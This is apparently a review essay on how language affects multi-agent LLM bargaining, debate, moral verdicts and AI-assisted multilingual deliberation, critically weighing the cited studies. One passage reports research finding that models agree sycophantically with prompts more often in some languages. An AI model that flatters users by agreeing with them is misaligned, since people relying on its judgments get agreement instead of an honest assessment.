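Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, had pairs of models bargain in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now old. Every model played every other in both roles, 30 times per game and language, for a total of 4,320 games:

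- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a pool of, say, 100 units. If the other player accepts, they split it that way. If not, both get nothing.
- In the buy-sell game, the seller has a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and they haggle over the difference.
- In the resource exchange game, each player starts with a different mix of two resources, such as 25 units of one and 5 of the other, and may try to end up with as many units as possible.

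| | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum: second player accepts | 93.1% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Ultimatum: opening offer | 43.3 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 38.0 |
| Ultimatum: second player's payoff | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.0 | 33.4 |
| Buy-sell: seller's share of 20 units | 7.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Exchange: units traded | 16.1 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| Exchange: first player's final total | 29.6 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 29.5 |

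Players accepted offers significantly less often in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English. Their opening offers were also lower in Punjabi, and they traded more in all three Indian languages. The split between buyer and seller did not change significantly, though haggling took slightly longer in Punjabi (3.4 rounds, against 3.1 in English).

Bargaining probably failed less often than the acceptance rates suggest. In the ultimatum game, the two players' average payoffs add up to about 98 units in English and 94 in Gujarati. If every deal split a pool of 100 units, only about 2% of English games and 6% of Gujarati games ended without a deal, perhaps because players could continue with counteroffers.

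In the resource exchange game, the players' average totals add up to 60 units in every language, so the extra trading created no additional units to share. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless describe the game as cooperative and see the extra trading as richer exploration.

The comparison to English is also flawed because only the agents using the three Indian languages were told, in English, to "speak and bargain only in" the assigned language and to negotiate accordingly. This reminder to bargain might explain a difference from English that appears in all three languages, such as the extra trading, which was nearly identical in each.

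The low opening offers in Punjabi are better evidence of a language effect, because they were also well below the offers in Gujarati and Hindi, where the agents got the same instruction. The difference remained when Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with two paraphrases of the instruction and with a version written in the target language. Across all versions, average opening offers were 37.4 to 41.1 units in Punjabi and 41.4 to 46.4 in the other languages.

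An opening offer comes before any exchange, so it can serve as a rough baseline for measuring whether bargaining amplifies the effect of language. The opening offer was 5.4 units lower in Punjabi than in English, but the second player's final payoff was only 2.9 units lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Bargaining seems to have reduced the language effect rather than amplified it, but this is weak evidence because payoffs varied widely between games.

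The choice of models affected the outcome far more than the language did. As a seller in English, GPT-4o got 19.1 to 20.0 of the 20 available units, while GPT-3.5 got less than one. GPT-4o's share fell to between 13.3 and 16.5 units in Gujarati, even though sellers overall did slightly better in Gujarati than in English. An average over several models can therefore hide a large change in one of them.

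### Playing with and without messages

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested amplification directly by comparing agents that sent each other a message before each choice with agents that didn't. They used GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, and native speakers corrected machine translations of the instructions. The agents played one round or ten, and the researchers told each agent to be cooperative or selfish.

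One of the two games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players try to keep their penalties low. These are the penalties in its standard version, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2 and 2 | 10 and 0 |
| First player defects | 0 and 10 | 6 and 6 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 4,320 games, the effect of messages depended on the model and the language. With Llama, messages reduced penalties in Arabic and in most of the English games but increased them in Vietnamese. Vietnamese still had the lowest penalties, and so the strongest cooperation, which means messages should have brought the three languages closer together. With GPT-4o, messages generally raised penalties slightly in all three languages.

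The other game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. If they match, one earns 10 points and the other 7, and if they don't, both earn nothing. With messages, Llama's rewards were equal or higher in Vietnamese and often slightly lower in English and Arabic, the reverse of its pattern in the first game. Buscemi and colleagues ran this game only a third as many times, and the results were unstable.

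Neither game supports a general rule that talking amplifies the effects of language. Buscemi and colleagues show their results as charts and did not test whether the gaps between languages changed, so the narrowing in the Prisoner's Dilemma is only suggestive. A follow-up with the same software, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), added a three-player game about contributing to a shared pot. The paper describes GPT-4o as extremely sensitive to language and Mistral's model as stable across languages.

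### What conferring does to moral verdicts

Bargaining agents have partly opposed goals, while agents that confer about a moral question usually look for a shared answer. Looking for a shared answer can change what they conclude, even if they all start with the same view.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it is to harm someone for a greater good. Each model answered alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself, which talked for six rounds and tried to agree.

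The groups were more willing than single models to accept harm in personal dilemmas like the footbridge, with about 1.8 times the odds of giving a rating above any given point on the scale. Their ratings didn't change significantly for impersonal dilemmas like the switch. All six models became more utilitarian in groups. The odds rose about fivefold for Gemma 3 but less than twofold for GPT-4.1, whose increase was significant only in groups of three.

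Averaging cannot explain this shift, because the members of a group were copies of one model, and their independent answers would have averaged about the same as that model's answers alone. Something about the discussion moved the ratings, although some of the change might come from six rounds of further thought rather than from hearing another agent.

Human groups also become more utilitarian, and Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes this to greater attention to consequences. The shift in the models had no single explanation. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when that brought the best outcome. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favorable to some choices with the worst overall outcome.

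### Who gives way

Whether a group changes its verdict also depends on its members and the order in which they speak. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 posts from the same Reddit forum as the Ghent experiment, chosen because commenters disagreed most about them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed the posts in pairs. The models in each pair chose among five verdicts and explained their choices until they agreed or had completed four rounds.

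In one version, both models answered at the same time and then read each other's answers. They changed their initial verdicts this often:

| Pair | Changes by each model |
|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| Gemini and GPT-4.1 | Gemini 41.2%, GPT-4.1 0.6% |

GPT-4.1 hardly ever yielded to another model, but when the models answered in turn, it readily followed the one before it. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round on 66% of posts when they answered independently, and on nearly 90% when GPT-4.1 answered after reading Claude's verdict. In the reverse order they agreed on only about 40%, so reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude less likely to share it.

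Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated how much an earlier answer influenced later ones, using a statistical model that accounted for each model's usual preferences and for the dilemma. One earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2 and Gemini's by 5.2, but had almost no effect on Claude's. Each experiment ran only once, so the totals are more reliable than the result for any single post.

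These differences determine which agent's language bias the group adopts. Suppose that Chinese makes Claude more lenient but has no effect on GPT-4.1. If Claude answers first and GPT-4.1 follows, the group would take on most of Claude's leniency. If they answer at the same time, GPT-4.1 would rarely change its answer, and much of the leniency would disappear as Claude adopted GPT-4.1's answers.

In other groups, members rarely change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), members switched options in 4.1–5.2% of turns, and in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons they kept their initial option throughout the discussion. All the questions were in English. If discussion has as little influence in other languages, most of any effect that language has on the first answers would remain in the final ones.

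### The untested combination

Keshmirian and colleagues did not vary the language, and neither did Sachdeva and van Nuenen. Testing whether conferring amplifies differences between languages would require agents working alone and in groups, in at least two languages. If the share of guilty verdicts differed by 4 percentage points between languages when the agents worked alone and by 10 when they conferred, conferring would have amplified the difference. Comparing a single agent in English with a group in Chinese would not separate the effect of conferring from the effect of language, since a single model's moral verdicts can already change with the language. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test for moral verdicts.

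The nearest work is *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which ran simulations of groups in 16 languages. All the agents in a simulation used the same language, and only the language changed between simulations. It reports that the effect of safety interventions could reverse depending on the language. To tell whether conferring enlarged such differences, researchers would also need results from single agents in the same languages.

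Language may affect how agents influence one another. The Chinese debates that Lai studied returned to earlier points more often than the English ones. Models' tendency to agree may also vary by language. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counted cases in which a model agreed with a prompt in exactly one language and was neutral or disagreed in all the others. That language was most often Chinese for Gemini and Arabic for GPT and Claude. An agent that agrees more easily in Arabic might also concede more easily in an Arabic discussion, but the study tested single models answering prompts.

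### Seven roles in the Tower of Babel

In all the groups so far, the agents shared a language. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee and colleagues gave each agent a different one. The paper mainly argues that developers should design models for many languages from the start, and it uses the experiment to illustrate this.

Seven agents played an economist, a doctor, a lawyer, a mathematician, a psychologist, a programmer and a historian. They answered exam questions from a collection called MMLU-Redux:

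1. Each agent proposes an answer.
2. The agents score one another's answers.
3. The scores determine which agents continue.
4. Those agents discuss the question and refine the answer.

Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 67.5% when the researchers got each agent to use a different language instead of English. The nine possible languages were English, Mandarin, isiZulu, Greek, Hungarian, Bengali, Quechua, Turkish and Romanian.

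The description of the experiment gives neither the number of questions nor a margin of error. A drop of 7.5 points could plausibly be chance with 200 questions, but that would be unlikely with 1,000.

The scores agents gave each other also seemed to depend on language. Greek-speaking agents scored Turkish-speaking ones about one standard deviation lower than agents using Western European languages, and Turkish-speaking agents did the same to Greek-speaking ones. Mukherjee and colleagues saw a weaker pattern between Romanian and Hungarian. Nearly all agents gave low scores to those using Quechua or isiZulu.

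Low scores could do harm here by keeping an agent with the right answer out of the discussion. But Mukherjee and colleagues call these patterns anecdotal and acknowledge that uneven fluency may explain some of them. An answer in poor Quechua, for example, may deserve its low score. The comparison for Greek and Turkish is also unclear, since English is the only Western European language on the list. Nine languages form 36 pairs, so a few would probably stand out by chance, and readers will notice the ones that match a historical rivalry.

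A better test would be to translate one answer into all nine languages and have the same agent score every version. Yin did something similar with English and Chinese, and the judges usually called a tie. That makes a strong bias between two widely used languages less likely, but it is weak evidence about Quechua.

### Understanding the language or working together

Mukherjee and colleagues also acknowledge that their design does not separate poor comprehension from poor coordination. An agent may be worse at exam questions in isiZulu, whoever its partners are, or each agent may do well in its own language while the group fails to combine the answers.

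Poor comprehension alone could cause a drop of this size. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) gave single agents the documents they needed to answer a question. When the instructions were in English but the documents were not, accuracy fell by 9.4 points for a 120-billion-parameter model and by 12.8 points for a 20-billion-parameter model.

Weak agents are also unlikely to abstain. Mukherjee and colleagues tested five leading models in 203 languages on tasks including translation and programming, and found that the models usually attempted the tasks even when they did them badly. Bad answers will enter the discussion like any others unless the group recognizes them.

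Coordination sometimes fails even when a model understands all the languages involved. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) examined agents on long multilingual tasks. Some misread figures or names in the original text and never recovered. Claude Opus 4.7 usually understood the text, but over many steps its Spanish or German output drifted from the source. This drift occurred within a single agent's work, so it shows only that similar drift is possible between agents.

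Separating the two explanations would require testing groups that each use only one of the nine languages, such as Greek or Turkish. If these groups averaged about 67.5%, weakness in the individual languages would account for the whole loss. If they averaged 73%, mixing the languages would account for 5.5 points of it.

### Making every agent use English

One obvious solution is to have all the agents communicate in English, whatever language the user speaks. Agrawal, Feng and Leung (2026), in *Translating the Translator*, measured what this costs with Aya 23, a small multilingual model. One agent read a passage and noted the relevant facts, and a second agent answered a question from those notes alone. In the English version, the first agent's notes were translated into English before the second agent saw them, and a third agent translated the answer back. The researchers asked 300 questions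 in each language:

| | One agent reads the passage | Two agents, user's language | Two agents, notes in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63.7% | 55.3% | 42.3% |
| Arabic | 54.7% | 43.0% | 26.3% |
| Chinese | 62.7% | 51.0% | 23.3% |
| Hindi | 57.0% | 44.3% | 13.7% |

Accuracy fell by 8 to 13 points when agents passed on notes without changing language, and by another 13 to 31 points when the notes went through English. In Hindi, 106 questions went from right to wrong when the notes were in English, and only 14 went from wrong to right.

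Some of this loss comes from the scoring, which required an exact match with a reference answer, so a correct answer could be marked wrong if translation changed its wording. When the scoring gave credit for words shared with the reference, the loss from using English shrank from 27.7 to 18.1 points in Chinese, but only from 30.6 to 27.9 in Hindi. The same small model also did all the translating, and a stronger one might lose much less. Still, a common language helps only if the translation into it is good enough.

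### Different training, one debate

Differences between agents can also be useful. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, using about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model had to classify the behavior in each story as following local etiquette, violating it or doing neither.

The seven models each had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their training differed. Two were mainly English, three were bilingual in English and either Korean or Chinese, and two were multilingual. All 21 pairs of models took part in multi-agent discussion, in which both models answered, commented on each other's answer and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided as judge.

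The models averaged about 67% accuracy alone and 76.3% after the discussion and any tie-breaking. The gap between cultures also narrowed, with average accuracy for the cultural groups rising from 96.0% to 97.2% of the level for English-speaking countries. The best pair, Gemma 2 and Aya 23, reached 79.7% accuracy and 99.4% on this measure of equality.

Some of the improvement came from the larger model, since it scored 79.2% by itself, more than most of the pairs it helped. The individual models had still improved before it was involved, to an average of 69.1% for one member of the pair and 74.2% for the other. But both members beat their own self-reflection scores in only 9 of the 21 pairs. The prompts also stated the relevant rule of etiquette, without which the small models were right only 43–51% of the time. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether the models could apply a rule,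 not whether they knew each country's customs.

The agents apparently debated only in English. Ki and colleagues varied the languages in the models' training but describe no condition that changed the language of the debate. Their results support combining models with different backgrounds. This is compatible with the losses in the Tower of Babel experiment, which used the same underlying model in different languages. Nobody has yet shown whether the Korean-English model would make a better case about Korean etiquette in Korean, or whether its partner would understand it.

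## Consensus tools for communities that speak different languages

The judge of an AI debate picks one of two answers. A town planning its public spaces may instead want a text that most residents can accept, and AI tools can draft one from what the residents write. If the residents speak different languages, the same draft may seem like a fair compromise in one language and one-sided in another, so whether they approve it could depend partly on the translation.

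### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Tessler and colleagues built the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind and tested it on groups of up to five people, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model, the reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
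4. The system counts the predicted rankings as ballots in a ranked-choice election and shows the winning drafts to the group.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and criticize the winner.
6. The system repeats the process with the criticisms added, and the participants choose between the old winner and the new one.

Participants endorsed the resulting statements more than those by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most.

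All the published trials took place in the United Kingdom, so they provide little evidence about a group that writes in Greek and Estonian. The reward model is the most likely weak point. A small, old model trained on people's real preferences predicted rankings better than a large general-purpose model, so a Greek version would probably need training data from Greek speakers.

Suppose the reward model predicts which of two drafts each person prefers, and is right 75% of the time for speakers of language A but only 55% of the time for speakers of language B. A right prediction adds a vote to the draft the person prefers, and a wrong one adds a vote to the other. With accuracy *p*, the preferred draft therefore gains a net *p* − (1 − *p*) votes on average, which is 0.5 for an A speaker and 0.1 for a B speaker. Although all ballots count equally, an A speaker has five times as much influence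 on which drafts the group sees. The participants' own rankings can't fix this, because they come later and include only the drafts already selected. Organizers could detect the problem by comparing predicted and actual rankings in each language.

Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design itself overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. The privacy may be a bigger problem when participants speak different languages, because a Greek speaker puzzled by a phrase in the statement can't ask the Estonian speaker what she meant.

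### Making everyone use one language

People have held multilingual assemblies for years without such tools. *Fostering Multilingual Deliberation through Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kalampokis, Karacapilidis and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways to do it: a common language, translation, and "linguistic federalism," which in an assembly would mean a separate discussion for each language. Each lets language affect the outcome at a different point.

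Requiring a common language removes translation errors but restricts who can take part. The Biergerkommitee Lëtzebuerg 2050, a citizens' assembly in Luxembourg, used a milder version of this rule. Members could speak Luxembourgish, French or German, but they had to understand all three because nobody translated. In Verhasselt's *Exploring the (e)quality of a multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026), participants described the discussions as respectful and of high quality, partly because of this language requirement, but recognized that it might exclude people. Their ratings can't be used to measure how much that matters because they don't include the views of anyone the requirement excluded.

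Deliberating only in English would exclude many Europeans. *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2025) reports that only about 40% of them believe they can hold a conversation in English, and that people with less education are less likely to believe this. In a focus group after another multilingual event, a woman from a rural area said the discussion would have gone more smoothly in English alone, but when asked about her own English, she admitted that she could not have followed it.

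A common language therefore disadvantages people who speak it badly or not at all. The final approval figure omits any who stay away, and those who take part may write shorter and vaguer opinions than they would in their own language, which would also give a reward model less information.

### Translating through a pivot language

The European Union has 24 official languages. Translating each one directly into every other takes 24 × 23, or 552, combinations. If everything is first translated into English, the pivot language, only 46 are needed, with 23 into English and 23 out of it. But an Estonian's remark then goes through two translations before a Greek hears it, while a remark in English goes through only one. If each translation kept a crucial word intact 95% of the time, the English speaker's word would get through 95% of the time and the Estonian's about 90%.

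European Citizens' Panels, in which randomly selected people advise the European Commission, combine human interpreters with machine translation. *Randomly selected people find common cause in 24 languages* (Pope, 2026) describes a panel that brought together 150 people for three weekends in 2025. They worked in 12 small groups, each with three or four languages. Every group edited the same English text, which a machine instantly translated into four other widely spoken languages, while interpreters covered the rest. Machine translation was worse for less common languages, and an Estonian interpreter recalled "foot and mouth disease" being translated as "football and infantry."

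That error is easy to spot, but a more plausible mistranslation can change a proposal without anyone noticing. *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* gives an eyewitness account of an earlier EU assembly, held in 2021, where a French speaker proposed something about *égalité* (equality). A Romanian moderator heard the proposal through an interpreter and typed it in Romanian, and Google Translate turned it back into French as *émancipation*. People who couldn't read English also had less control over the final text, because facilitators treated the English version as the standard. One facilitator said that a proposal that was good in English should be satisfactory.

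People sometimes misunderstand each other even when the translation is correct. When Swedes at the same assembly talked about the welfare state, Romanian participants took the term to mean something different. These examples come from one observer's notes on five discussion groups, so they show that such problems happen but not how often.

Interpretation also slows people down and removes much of the anger or irony from their voices. That may help quieter participants, because people find it harder to interrupt. Kalampokis and colleagues cite research suggesting that interpreters simplify and neutralize what people say, which may reduce conflict. But it may also mean that a group seeking consensus agrees to something milder than what the speaker said.

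The best figures come from Europolis, a 2009 event at which 348 EU citizens discussed immigration and climate change with interpreters. Fiket, Olsen and Trenz report in *Confronting European Diversity* (2014) that only 12% of participants found language a barrier and 88% thought everyone took part equally. But recordings of four of the 25 groups showed some unequal participation. In one group with an English-speaking moderator, British and Irish participants made 69% of the contributions to the opening discussion, after adjusting for their numbers. In another with an Italian-speaking moderator, Italians made 65%, Swedes 23% and Spaniards 12%, and by the final discussion the Spaniards had stopped contributing.

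The other two groups showed no such pattern, and four groups are too few to establish that the moderator's language matters. But the recordings show that a group can be lopsided even at an event most participants consider fair. The Habermas Machine avoids this problem by taking one written opinion from each person.

Using a pivot language mostly disadvantages speakers of small languages. Their words go through more translations, machines translate them less well, and they depend more on interpreting equipment. At the 2021 assembly, a 77-year-old Hungarian man was cut off from his group when his connection to the interpreters failed.

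### Talking separately and reconciling the results

Belgium has two large language communities, and most tables at its national assemblies use only one language. The Luxembourg city of Esch-sur-Alzette tried to avoid this in 2026. *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026) reports that the organizers first mixed the languages in small groups, with facilitators and members translating for one another. Conversation slowed, and some of the 40 members hesitated to speak. After the first session, the organizers grouped people by language.

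They used an AI platform called Dembrane to connect the groups. A phone on each table recorded the discussion, and the platform transcribed and summarized it. Members corrected the summary, which the platform could then translate for the other groups, so a facilitator who spoke no French could follow the French discussions.

MacDonald-Nelson and Terry consider the arrangement a success, but their organization, DemocracyNext, helped design the assembly. They also give no error rates, so their account doesn't show whether Dembrane transcribed or summarized French better than Luxembourgish. Another Luxembourg assembly, the Klima-Biergerrot, combined language-based groups with interpreters and required fluency in only one of its three languages. In *Deliberative democracy amidst the Tower of Babel* (2026), Verhasselt concludes that relaxed language requirements like this can widen participation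 if the organizers have enough resources.

In separate groups, people can speak freely, but the others learn what they said only through a summary. If the summary leaves out the French group's main objection, the other groups won't hear it, whereas people at a mixed table may still ask about a sentence they missed. The same model can also slant supposedly neutral text differently in different languages, so two summaries might differ more than the discussions did. The members' corrections in Esch guard against errors in the summary but not in a later translation. Someone who attended one group and reads the other group's language would have to check the translation.

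The groups also cannot question each other directly, and people whose language has few local speakers may have no group of their own. In Esch, a Turkish speaker joined the French-speaking groups with her husband as interpreter.

An AI tool could follow the same plan by drafting a statement for each table and then combining the statements, but it can't determine which way of counting votes in the final round is fair. Suppose 100 people sit at ten tables, seven for speakers of language A and three for speakers of language B. If each table has one vote, each person counts about equally. If each language has one vote, each B speaker counts about 2.3 times as much as each A speaker (70 ÷ 30).

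### When 61% approval is not enough

The same choice arises when people vote on a finished statement. Suppose that the 100 people vote as follows:

| | Voters | Approve | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of A | 70 | 49 | 70% |
| Speakers of B | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Everyone | 100 | 61 | 61% |

The statement passes if it needs a majority of all voters and fails if it needs a majority in each group. Both rules can produce uncomfortable results. Under the first, 51 speakers of A could pass a statement that every speaker of B rejected. Requiring two-thirds of all votes wouldn't prevent this, since the 70 speakers of A could still pass it alone. Under the second, 15 of the 30 speakers of B could block a statement that the other 85 people support, because the remaining 15 aren't a majority of their group.

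Before treating the 40% as a disagreement, the organizers should find out whether the B speakers rejected the policy or only its translated wording. They could commission a second, independent translation and have the B speakers rate both versions in random order. If 17 of the 30 approved the new version, the statement would pass under either rule. But a bilingual reader would have to confirm that the new translation is more accurate and not just softer, because otherwise the two communities would have approved different policies.

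The A speakers should also rate a reworded version, to measure how much wording alone changes approval. If the 30 B speakers are a random sample of a larger community, approval in that community could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, so the vote doesn't establish that most B speakers are opposed.

Some widely used tools measure agreement across groups that are based on voting patterns, regardless of language. On Polis, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike. Community Notes, on the social network X, publishes a note on a post when people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. The 21 speakers of A and 18 speakers of B who rejected the statement above might end up in the same group. A statement could then win majorities in every opinion group and still fail among speakers of B, and the organizers would notice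 only if they had recorded which language each person used. No published experiment on either tool appears to show whether the same statements win different support when people read them in different languages.

### Arguments for and against one verdict in every language

A better translation can remove a false disagreement, but some disagreements may remain however good the translation is. If they do, it is unclear whether an AI judge should give the same verdict in every language.

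The case for consistency rests on equal treatment. If two neighbors did the same thing, a judge should not blame one because she described it in German and excuse the other because he described it in French. Consistency also makes the judge easier to hold to account. If verdicts depended on language, people could choose the language that favored them, and an auditor who checked the English verdicts would learn little about verdicts in other languages.

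The case for variation is that languages may divide up the world differently. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, illustrate this with two stories from an earlier survey. In one, a person who has never skied studies skiing from textbooks and videos. In the other, a person gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training. Speakers of English and Japanese said whether the person knew how to do it:

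| | English speakers who said yes | Japanese speakers who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Studied skiing but never skied | 19% | 68% |
| Can sing well but never trained | 79% | 17% |

A general tendency to say yes more often in one language can't explain this, because the gap reverses between the stories. Mizumoto and colleagues think the English phrase is mostly about ability and the Japanese one is not. Yet each is the normal translation of the other, and translation programs reliably turned one into the other and back. So a sentence can be true in English while its correct translation is false in Japanese. In such cases, a model can't both give the same answer in the two languages and answer as the speakers of each would.

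In 2024, Mizumoto and colleagues put these stories and two similar ones to chatbots now long out of date. ChatGPT and Claude mostly said no to everything in both languages, while Microsoft's Copilot came closest to matching the speakers of each. With only five or ten attempts per question, the results show little more than that both patterns occur. They do reveal a weakness in the argument for consistency, because a chatbot that denies in both languages that the singer knows how to sing is consistent but disagrees with most English speakers. A judge could also be consistent by applying the English meaning everywhere.

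### A ski job and a care home

Suppose a ski resort advertises in English and Japanese for staff who "know how to ski," and a woman who has only read about skiing applies. Whether she qualifies is a factual question. The argument for consistency is that she should get the same answer whichever advertisement she saw, because the job is the same. The argument for variation is that rejecting her would misread the Japanese advertisement, since most Japanese speakers would say she knows how to ski.

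Both arguments are partly right, and the conflict disappears if the resort asks whether she can get down a particular slope without falling. That question has one answer in both languages. Variation in meaning is therefore a good reason to make a factual question more precise before the debate starts, but not to accept two answers to the precise version. This works because the resort knows what it needs. If the debate were about what knowledge is, nobody could settle it by picking a more convenient question, and Mizumoto and colleagues doubt that there has to be a single correct answer.

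In a moral example, a man moves his elderly mother into a care home, and his two sisters ask an AI judge whether he wronged her, one in Hindi and the other in English. They are asking about the same act in the same family, so different verdicts would be hard to defend, and consistency is again the better choice.

Different verdicts are easier to defend when the families differ. In one community, parents may plan their lives around their children looking after them. In another, the mother may have saved for years to pay for a home of her choice. Such facts about the family and its community can change whether the son broke a promise or failed in a duty. But they can be stated in either language, and the judge should then reach the same verdict in both.

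Organizers can test for this with the four-version design from *ROK-FORTRESS*, which varies the language and the setting separately. A change in setting may justify a different verdict, but a verdict that changes only with the language needs an explanation. If the question leaves out the setting, the language may hint at it but isn't enough to identify it, since Hindi speakers, for example, also live in London. The judge should ask for the setting or state which one it assumed.

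A difference in setting can't justify every answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, separate issues of consensus from issues of pluralism. An issue is one of consensus if law, science or ethical convention supports a single standard, and one of pluralism if no single standard applies and conclusions depend on people's beliefs. They used this distinction to label 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. On consensus issues, an answer had to hold to the accepted standard and make no excuses for wrongdoing. On pluralism issues, it had to include the main perspectives, respect local laws and sensitivities, and avoid pushing one side. Factual errors counted against an answer on either kind of issue.

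The care home is probably a pluralism issue. If the son had beaten his mother, that would be a consensus issue, and the judge should condemn it in every language and setting. This division keeps what is reasonable in both arguments, but someone has to decide which issues belong where. Chen and colleagues also ask whether an issue is global or regional, so a consensus can exist in only one region. A regional consensus may reflect unjust laws or a government that silences dissent. Respecting local sensitivities could then mean siding with the majority against the person who asked for help.

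Chen and colleagues tried to show how much values differ by having Gemini 3.1 Pro play people from ten national backgrounds and judge 500 answers. Every pair of characters agreed on fewer than 90% of the answers, and four pairs, including the Arab and German characters, agreed on fewer than 70%. This is evidence of how Gemini imagines people from these backgrounds. Researchers would have to survey real people to find out where they differ.

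Communities that share a town also have to make some decisions together. Each family can decide where its own mother lives, but the town has to make one decision about whether to pay for a new care home. If 70% of A speakers and 40% of B speakers support paying for it, the council would learn more from those two figures and a checked translation of the B speakers' objections than from a statement mild enough for both groups to accept.
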